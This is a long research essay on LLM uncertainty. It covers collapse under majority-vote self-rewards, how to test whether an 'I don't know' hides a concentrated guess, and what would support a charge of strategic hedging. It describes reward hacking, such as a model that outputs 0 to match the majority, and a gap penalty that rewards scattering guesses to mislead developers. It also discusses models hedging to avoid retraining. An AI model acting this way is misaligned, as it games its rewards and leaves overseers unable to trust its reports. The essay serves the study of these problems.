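He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how majority rewards change a model's answers. They start from a common training objective, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If a round of training fully achieves this objective, the majority answer's share changes from $p$ to

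$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the majority answer's weight by $e$, or about 2.72, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share of 0.40, its weight becomes 1.09 while the others keep their combined weight of 0.60, so its new share is 1.09/1.69, or 0.64. The next two rounds raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93.

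Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. A person would make the same change after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.72. Three rounds correspond to a ratio of about 20, which is much stronger evidence than any of the agreement results in the earlier table. But the model has seen no evidence about the question, only which answer it already gave most often.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and every update increases its share. Real updates go only part of the way towards the optimum, so they take longer. The proof applies equally to right and wrong answers. For one experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 training steps, the majority answers were consistently wrong and agreement was still rising towards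 its maximum. The model nevertheless improved on two other mathematics tests.

### Gains followed by collapse

With longer training on more questions, accuracy often rises and then falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer. On two of them, its best scores on separate tests matched those from training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, just as agreement rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always match the majority.

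A model can collapse in this way while still working out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority rewards. One question was about how much sugar to dissolve, and the other was about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model derived the correct result for both in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every sampled reply ended in 0, so a supervisor who looked only at the final answers would see perfect agreement.

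He et al. compared five rewards based on agreement or certainty, and all of them eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply produced very short replies, and rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text. Majority voting deteriorated more slowly, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

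Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for this threshold. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the log-odds $z_i$ of one answer to problem $i$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

$N$ is the number of problems, $\eta$ is the step size, and $F$ is the average push from the vote, which favours whichever answer leads. The first term is the push from the problem's own votes. It weakens as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term comes from parameters that move every problem towards the same answer. Its strength depends on $\lambda$ and on the average push over all problems, $\langle F\rangle$, but not on $N$.

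If half the problems lean each way, the average push is zero, but random variation in the samples can create an imbalance that grows while the model is undecided on most problems. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Ding tested this on a small network that compared sums of digits. A version built without a shared direction collapsed only after one was added. Predictions based on the untrained network were right about whether collapse was likely in only 71% of cases, and most of the errors were underestimates of the risk.

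Several remedies delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues tracked accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and stopped training when it peaked. They also kept training stable by taking votes from the original model instead of the one being trained. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a method that uses rephrased questions kept voting accuracy stable where plain majority rewards caused it to fall. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with external tools, which provide evidence that the model's own votes cannot.

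### Gains and losses on individual questions

Average accuracy can hide problems on which a model gets worse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems as three models trained with TTRL. The models solved 44.5% of the problems both before and after training, became less accurate on 21.6%, and learned to solve only 0.7%. Once a wrong answer had won the vote for a while, the right one rarely recovered.

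Lin and colleagues describe the 21.6% as problems that went from correct to incorrect, but many of the losses must have been partial. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, they put 53.8% of problems in this group. If the model had ended up getting all of these problems wrong every time, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, yet it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why the average can improve despite many wrong votes. Training combines the updates from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's reply to it. If the wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the correct votes. In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers,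 within the margin of error.

Errors that follow a common rule do not cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed about 20% of the correct rewards, the direction of the average update did not change. When they reversed the same share based on the length of the reply, the cosine similarity between the average update and the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

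They then trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps. When they rewarded replies that matched the majority answer, the accuracy of a single reply to MATH-500 problems rose by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 replies rose by only 2.6. When they rewarded correct answers, the gains were 26.2 and 9.9 points. Majority rewards therefore mostly made the model's individual replies agree with the answer it already gave by majority vote.

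### When "I don't know" takes part in the vote

These studies mostly use mathematics problems on which models attempt an answer. Suppose instead that a model replies "I don't know" 40% of the time, gives answer A 35% of the time and answer B 25% of the time. If the program counts "I don't know" as an answer, it wins the vote and the idealised rule increases its share. If the program ignores "I don't know" in the vote and gives it no reward, A wins.

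| | "I don't know" | A | B | A's share of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Three rounds, hedges counted | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 58% |
| Three rounds, hedges ignored | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 97% |

When hedges count, the model eventually declines almost every time, but the ratio of A to B stays at 7 to 5. If forcing a guess only removes the hedge, A will still receive 58% of the guesses. The treaty model, which hedged twelve times, answered 1987 seven times and answered 1989 once, would behave similarly. After three rounds it would decline 97% of the time, and seven-eighths of its answers would still be 1987. The gap between hedge and guess would widen, although the model had neither lost information nor gained a reason to conceal it.

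When hedges do not count, the model comes to favour A strongly without learning anything about the question. A supervisor who saw 97% of its guesses agree could easily mistake this effect of training for firm knowledge.

Small details of the software can determine which of these happens. Shafayat and colleagues hold the vote only among replies from which their program can extract an answer. A plain "I don't know" would normally get no vote and earn no reward under their formula, but it might count as a vote if the model put those words where the final answer goes. Zuo and colleagues' published sample code has no step for removing failed extractions, so how it treats hedges would depend on what the extraction program returns.

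Real training does not keep the ratio of A to B exactly constant. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give the change that a group of $G$ samples makes to an answer's raw score $z_a$ under a common algorithm:

$$\Delta z_a \propto \frac{N_a}{G}\left(\mathbf{1}\{a = L\} - \frac{N_L}{G}\right)$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of votes for answer $a$, $L$ is the winner, and $\mathbf{1}\{a=L\}$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. If the hedge wins with the shares above, the score changes are proportional to +0.24 for the hedge, −0.14 for A and −0.10 for B. A loses more than B because the model gives it more often, so more of its samples go unrewarded. If the hedge keeps winning and the steps are small, A's share of the non-hedge answers falls from 58% to about 53% by the time the hedge reaches 93%. The forced guesses would then understate the model's original preference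 for A.

Shared parameters can change the ratio further in either direction. For example, lowering B's score may also lower A's, and training on other questions may raise one answer's score but not the other's. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions until one option reached a probability of 95%. When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the option that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing. A model that now gives A almost every time may therefore have preferred B before training. When two responses start close together, such as a hedge at 40% and A at 35%, the outcome also depends on luck in the first few votes.

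"I don't know" may be especially likely to spread because it fits every question. The correct answers to different mathematics problems usually differ, so their pushes on a shared parameter tend to cancel. If a hedge is the most common answer to most questions, those votes all push the parameter the same way from the start, and Ding's average push $\langle F\rangle$ is nonzero even without random variation. The hedge would also be the kind of common error that Wilson and colleagues found does not cancel. This is an inference from their results, which come from training without hedges.

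### What rewarded agreement can tell a supervisor

A supervisor can use a model's agreement with itself to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this hardly works if the model nearly always agrees with itself on both. Suppose that, before training, a model shows high agreement on 60% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. High agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises a 50% chance of being right to 75%. If training raises these rates to 99% and 95%, the ratio falls to 1.04, and high agreement raises the chance only to 51%.

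Wilson and colleagues measured a change in this direction. As they trained Qwen3-4B on majority votes, the difference between its average majority reward and its accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. The difference stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when they trained the model on correct answers. The 32 problems that He and colleagues chose are a more extreme case, in which agreement is close to its maximum and the majority answer is never correct.

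Training can still make the answers more trustworthy on average. After Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its samples agreed on a single answer to nearly every problem, and it remained more accurate than before. A supervisor would have good reason to trust that model more than the original, but could no longer use differences in agreement to decide which of its answers to check. Samples from a version saved before training would be more useful for that.

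Ordinary training after pretraining also narrows a model's answers, as the OLMo-2 results showed, so even a model that was never rewarded for agreement is not a perfectly neutral source. Majority rewards differ because training optimises the same quantity that the supervisor measures.

### Penalising the gap between hedges and guesses

A developer who dislikes hedges that understate a model's belief might penalise the gap itself. The penalty could be

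$$w\,|d - c|$$

where $d$ is how decisively the model words its ordinary reply, $c$ is the majority share of its forced guesses, and $w$ is the strength of the penalty. If "I don't know" counts as a decisiveness of 0, the treaty model has a gap of 0.85. It could close the gap by replying "very probably 1987", which is the result the developer wants. But it could also keep saying "I don't know" and spread its forced guesses evenly over twenty years, which would reduce the gap to 0.05.

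The following is an argument about incentives, not an experimental finding. Suppose the developer also gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong answer, and that the model's usual guess on such questions is right 60% of the time. With $w = 1$, the model's options score as follows.

| Behaviour | Score for the reply | Gap penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", 85% of guesses agree | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
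| "Very probably 1987", 85% of guesses agree | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| "I don't know", guesses spread over twenty years | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Scattering the guesses scores best here, as it would for any $w$ below 4. The model could learn to do this without intending to hide anything, because training would reinforce whichever behaviour scored higher. The developer would then see a small gap and might conclude that the hedges had become honest, even though the guesses had stopped showing which answer the model favoured.

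Scattering their guesses might be hard for models to learn, since GPT-4o was poor at following instructions to answer randomly. But a penalty applied over many training steps could change the answer probabilities directly.

Two changes to the training would discourage scattering. The developer could also reward correct forced guesses on questions with known answers, so that the model would lose points by abandoning a good guess. Or the developer could measure $c$ on a fixed copy of the model, much as Shafayat and colleagues took their votes from the original model. The new model could then reduce the penalty only by changing its wording, not by scattering its guesses. Eikema and colleagues did roughly this in their fine-tuning, where they matched the hedges to samples collected before training began. However, a fixed copy becomes out of date as the model learns, so wording that matches the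 old guesses may no longer match the new ones.

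## How can a concentrated guess after a hedge be tested and interpreted?

Anyone who can open new conversations with a chatbot can check whether its "I don't know" understated a belief. The user records how often the model hedges, asks it to guess anyway, groups the guesses by meaning, and calculates an uncertainty interval for the share of the most common one. The user then runs controls, because seventeen guesses of 1987 could also come from a default answer or the prompt's wording.

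### From the hedge rate to an interval

To find the hedge rate, the user asks the plain question at least twenty times, in separate conversations and at neutral sampling settings. The user decides beforehand which replies count as declining. Moon had a language model sort replies this way. A second language model agreed with it about abstentions 97.5% of the time, and a program that looked for set phrases in the first sentence agreed 93.8%. Twenty replies are few enough to read by hand, but someone testing hundreds of questions needs an automatic grader and should check a sample of its decisions.

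Each forced guess should also come from a separate conversation, because the model might copy earlier guesses that appear in the same one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that their models could not distinguish text they had written from text supplied by someone else. Twenty matching guesses from one conversation could therefore be one guess copied nineteen times. The instruction should demand a year without adding encouragement or hints.

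When the answer is a date, you can usually group replies by meaning just by extracting the year from each one. Longer answers need more care. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports that changing only the method of deciding whether two answers are equivalent raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and question sets.

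The user should choose a standard of agreement, such as at least 17 matching guesses in 20, before collecting any guesses. The interval calculated earlier for 17 out of 20, from 0.64 to 0.95, accounts only for chance variation under one prompt.

### Controls for wording, order and model

Using several forcing prompts shows whether the agreement depends on one instruction. In an invented example, a user draws 20 guesses with each of five prompts, and 1987 makes up 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 20% of the guesses. In total, 74 of the 100 guesses are 1987, and the standard interval for that share is 65% to 82%. That interval is too narrow because the guesses come from only five prompts. Ding had a similar problem with 53 participants who wrote their own prompts, and handled it by repeatedly resampling the participants and then the questions within each participant's results. Resampling the five prompts,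 and then the guesses within each, widens the interval to roughly 45% to 90%. The user should also reread the fifth prompt, which may hint at another year.

Paraphrasing the question tests whether the guess is a reaction to one phrase in it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used 30 paraphrases of each question, with varied instructions and sampling settings, to label whether a model could reach the right answer under any of them. About ten variants gave similar labels to the full set, with a kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so ten paraphrases are a reasonable start. However, the study needed only one variant to produce the right answer, and the treaty user wants to know whether most variants produce the same answer.

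Paraphrases can also reveal that a question is ambiguous. If the model answers 1987 when the question says "signed" and 1986 when it says "concluded", it may be dating two different events. Measures of agreement are unreliable on such questions. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. The researchers tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty ranked answers by reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with a single answer, 0.429 on those with several, and 0.444 on a mix of the single-answer and incomplete questions. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing measures were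 close to random on ambiguous questions.

If the user offers a list of years, shuffling the list distinguishes a preference for 1987 from a preference for its position. Both models that Ding tested this way chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever answer it contained.

Asking a second model, preferably from another developer, can show that the guess is peculiar to the first one. If the second model consistently gives a different answer, such as 1962, at least one of them is wrong. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a measure that combines disagreement between models with a single model's self-consistency. On ten tasks, the combined measure identified unreliable answers better than other measures did.

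Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because they share defaults as well as knowledge. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one answer to questions with many acceptable answers, and "oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were mustard. Two models that both answer 1987 might likewise share only a default year.

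### Matched questions with no knowable answer

To find out how often guesses agree by default, the user needs questions that resemble the original but have no answer. For example, the user could invent fishing treaties between pairs of real countries, check that no such treaties exist, and make the model guess the date of each one twenty times. The model cannot have learned these dates, so any agreement must come from its general habits or from clues in the question, such as the countries' names.

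The invented treaties have to be plausible. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) included both obvious inventions and plausible ones, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and the models reported their highest confidence on the plausible ones. An absurd treaty might therefore produce different behaviour from an obscure but real one. Many standard unanswerable questions are also poor matches. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) sorted a sample of them into five kinds, including philosophical questions, matters of taste and speculation about the future. A model can recognise most of these as unanswerable without checking whether it knows a particular fact.

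A model may also be able to recognize unanswerable questions by their grammar. Most tests in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) paired unanswerable questions about the future with answerable ones about the present, so a model could have succeeded by declining everything in the future tense. Another test therefore included answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. The trained model answered 95.8% of these future questions and declined all of the present ones, which rules out a rule based on tense alone. But many of the unanswerable questions contained words such as "hidden" or "covered", which the model could also have used as clues. Invented treaties should therefore match the real one in grammar, length and the familiarity of the countries, and the model should hedge about them roughly as often as about the real one.

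The user should record which year the model gives and how often it repeats that year. If the answer for most of the invented treaties is also 1987, the guess contains little information about the real treaty. If the model keeps giving the same year for each invented treaty, but the year differs between treaties, it may be inferring a date from the countries involved. An estimate made that way could be sensible, but it is not knowledge of when these two countries signed.

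Questions about invented treaties cannot reveal errors the model learned from its training data, because no source gives a wrong date for a treaty that doesn't exist. The user also needs matched questions about facts the model knows, to measure how often its guesses agree in that case.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that at least 17 of 20 guesses agree on 80% of the questions a model knows and on 30% of matched unknowable ones. Suppose also that, before seeing any guesses, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the model knows the treaty's date. This prior should come from similar questions that the model declined. If the model then gives 1987 at least 17 times, the probability that it knows the date is

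$$P(\text{knows}\mid\text{agreement})=\frac{0.25\times0.80}{0.25\times0.80+0.75\times0.30}\approx0.47$$

Agreement nearly doubles the probability that the model knows the date, but it still probably does not. If fewer than 17 guesses had agreed, the same calculation would have lowered the probability to about 0.09. The result depends heavily on how often the model's guesses agree when it does not know the date.

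| Unknowable questions on which at least 17 of 20 guesses agree | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 0.31 |

A handful of matched questions is too few to determine which row of the table applies. If guesses converged for 3 of 10 invented treaties, the 95% interval for the default rate would run from 11% to 60%, nearly the table's whole range. With 12 of 40, it would run from 18% to 45%, and the probability that the model knows would range from about 0.60 at the low end of that interval to 0.37 at the high end.

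Learned errors would lower these figures. Suppose the model has learned a wrong date for 10% of such treaties and repeats those dates as consistently as right ones. Its guesses for the other 65% of treaties whose dates it does not know converge 30% of the time. The probability that it knows the date then falls from 0.47 to 0.42.

### Repeating a candidate in the prompt

Another test checks how easily a suggested answer changes the model's reply. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed it in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024) to distinguish answers that vary because the model lacks knowledge from answers that vary because several are correct. If a model has learned several species that a treaty covers, mentioning cod should have little effect on how likely it is to name herring. If it has not learned a date, it may repeat whatever date the prompt mentions.

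Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the procedure. The researcher samples some answers, adds each one to the original prompt, and asks again. The score is the mutual information between the first answer $i$ and the second answer $t$, which measures how much the second depends on the first:

$$I=\sum_{i,t}\mu(i)\,\mu(t\mid i)\,\ln\frac{\mu(t\mid i)}{\sum_j\mu(j)\,\mu(t\mid j)}$$

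Here $\mu(i)$ is the probability of answer $i$ to the original prompt, and $\mu(t\mid i)$ is the probability of answer $t$ once the prompt contains $i$. If the suggestion makes no difference, the score is 0.

As an invented example, suppose a model first answers 1987 with 85% probability and 1986 with 15%. When the prompt includes 1987, the model repeats that year 95% of the time, and when it includes 1986, the model repeats that year 70% of the time. The score is about 0.16 nats, so the suggestions affected the model's answers.

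This score is poorly suited to concentrated guesses because it cannot exceed the entropy of the first answers, which is 0.42 nats in the example. If the model always answered 1987, the limit would be 0, and a default guess would get the same score as firm knowledge. The treaty user could therefore add a year that the model rarely gives, such as 1979, and see how far the share of 1987 falls.

Tests of this approach and of a similar one have had mixed results. Sharma and David later tested an adapted version on programming problems, drawing five programs per problem and grouping those that behaved identically. On easy problems, semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests that GPT-3.5's program passed, compared with −0.22 for the repeated-prompt score. A stronger negative correlation means a better warning of errors. They suggest that the problems were unambiguous, which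 left little legitimate variety for the test to separate out. Their results call for some caution because their worked example wrongly gives a score of 2.18 for three groups of programs, when the maximum for three groups is ln 3, or 1.10.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, had already tried a similar method on ordinary text. Where a small model was unsure of the next token but a larger model was confident, they attributed the small model's doubt to ignorance. They then showed the small model the passage followed by a candidate token, repeated the passage, and measured how sure the model had become of the next token. For LLaMA models, this separated ignorance from cases where several tokens could reasonably come next, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71. For Pythia models, it was barely better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.54.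 The result also depended on formatting, as one LLaMA score fell from 0.68 to 0.56 without a marker between the two copies of the passage.

The small model was undecided on these passages, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when a model strongly favours one answer. A model can also abandon an answer it would otherwise get right. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), GPT-5 was 81.6% accurate on a ranking task without help, but had a suggestibility score of 74% when given incorrect critiques.

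The effect of repetition varies between models too. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated statements higher truth ratings but GPT-5-nano did not. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) repeated content up to 1,000 times and found that the effect could level off, appear late or never appear. The treaty user therefore has to run the same test on known and invented treaties. If 1979 displaces the usual answer about equally often in both groups, the test is measuring how suggestible the model is. Even a clear difference would not show that 1987 is correct, because an error the model has learned may be as hard to displace as a fact.

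### Asking the model to judge its own guess

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The user shows the model the question and the answer 1987, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure and found that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, and that larger models did better.

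They also found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes the judgement harder. The probabilities matched accuracy well when the prompt included worked examples, but less well without them. Showing a model many of its other samples before asking about one of them improved its judgement, perhaps because it could then compare 1987 with 1986 and 1988.

Moon asked for P(True) in a new conversation and averaged the results over both orders of the two options. On average, the models' own abstentions included about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than if the same number had been chosen by lowest P(True). P(True) was therefore a slightly better guide than the hedges, though the comparison varied between model versions and depended on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts. The adjustment that converts P(True) into a chance of being right worked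 poorly when Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, so the treaty user would need to fit it to questions similar to their own.

Ding compared P(True) with agreement on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.19 for P(True) and 0.21 for the model's confidence stated as a percentage. With only 50 questions, the uncertainty intervals overlap too much to show which measure is best. On competition mathematics, the correlation for P(True) was 0.12.

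Agreement between repeated answers is unreliable evidence when a model has a stable default. P(True) can help, since a model may often answer 1987 yet give that answer a low rating. But P(True) is also unreliable when an answer merely sounds plausible. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that models may accept a claim because they cannot refute it. It cites evidence that their probabilities for mutually exclusive claims can add up to more than 1. The user can check for this by asking about 1979, 1986, 1987 and 1988 in separate conversations. If every year gets a rating of 0.7, the ratings add up to 2.8, and the rating for 1987 shows little more than that a treaty in that year is plausible.

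Stated confidence can be even worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Mason and Anand asked models from four families how confident they were, the AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to report more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Many of the questions were about made-up things, which probably made this effect stronger than it would be on ordinary questions. Agreement and P(True) don't reliably detect learned errors either, because a model that has learned a wrong date may both repeat it and judge it true.

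### Reading the results

The table below applies to a question that the model often declines to answer. "Understated belief" here means a preference about this particular treaty, although a default also counts as a belief in the operational sense.

| Forced guesses | Other prompts and paraphrases | Matched unknowable questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 1987 | Mostly 1987 | Guesses usually scatter | Understated belief |
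| Mostly 1987 | Mostly 1987 | Guesses converge about as often | Default guess |
| Mostly 1987 with one prompt | Year changes or guesses scatter | Either result | Response to wording |
| Scattered | Scattered | Guesses usually scatter | Honest uncertainty |
| Interval spans the chosen standard | Mixed results | Too few questions | Undecided |

An understated belief may still be wrong, and a default guess can accompany an accurate hedge. "Honest uncertainty" means only that the hedge fits the guesses. An ambiguous question, or knowledge that the model cannot express, could produce the same pattern. When results fall between these rows, as they often do, the user should report the shares and intervals without assigning a category.

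### What a charge of strategic hedging would need

Showing that a model understated its belief does not explain why it hedged. A test that threatens retraining, like the one suggested earlier, needs a comparison with a harmless consequence. In an invented example, the model declines 60% of the time with no stated consequences, 62% when a correct answer will change the colour of a report, and 95% when a correct answer will lead to retraining. When forced to guess, it answers 1987 about 85% of the time in all three conditions. The harmless consequence controls for the effect of adding a sentence. The stable guesses show that the threat did not change which answer the model favours.

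The pattern should hold across several wordings and many questions, and it should reverse when declining leads to retraining. Even then, the model might have learned to be cautious whenever a prompt mentions retraining, so the claim that it hedges to avoid retraining also needs evidence that the expected result influenced the reply. For example, the model's written reasoning might mention avoiding retraining, and removing that reasoning might make the hedge disappear.

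A formal result also limits what good behaviour can establish. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Wherever the evaluators judge correctly, an agent that reports what it believes behaves identically to one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge true. In one of their examples, developers can check a weather agent's answers about temperature and rainfall but have no measurements of sunshine, so correct answers about the first two do not guarantee that the agent is honest about sunshine.

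Similarly, a model whose hedges are accurate on questions with known answers might hedge differently on questions whose answers nobody can check. The theorem rules out a guarantee for an idealised agent, but experiments can still make one explanation much more likely than another.

### Using the guess, flagging it and judging honesty

Whether to use the guess depends on how likely it is to be correct and how much harm an error would do. In the worked example, the probability that the model has learned the date is 0.47. If we assume that it would otherwise be right by luck one time in ten, the chance that 1987 is correct is about 0.52. That might be enough to decide which volume of a treaty archive to open first, but not to print the date in a legal document.

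Flagging a guess for review requires less evidence, because a person will check it before anyone relies on it. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 questions on which the model hedged, with the same rates as in the example. The model knows 250 of the answers, and its repeated guesses agree with each other on 200 of those questions and on 225 of the other 750. The developer would have to review 425 questions to find 200 that the model knew. This could be worthwhile if each review means looking up a date for a minute, but perhaps not if it takes a specialist a day.

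Judging the model dishonest requires the most evidence, and a higher majority share cannot provide it. If the default rate were 10%, the probability that the model knew the date would rise to 0.73, but the developer would still have no evidence about why it declined. A mistaken judgement could also do harm, because a developer who trained the model to answer all 425 flagged questions would be teaching it to answer 225 whose answers it did not know.
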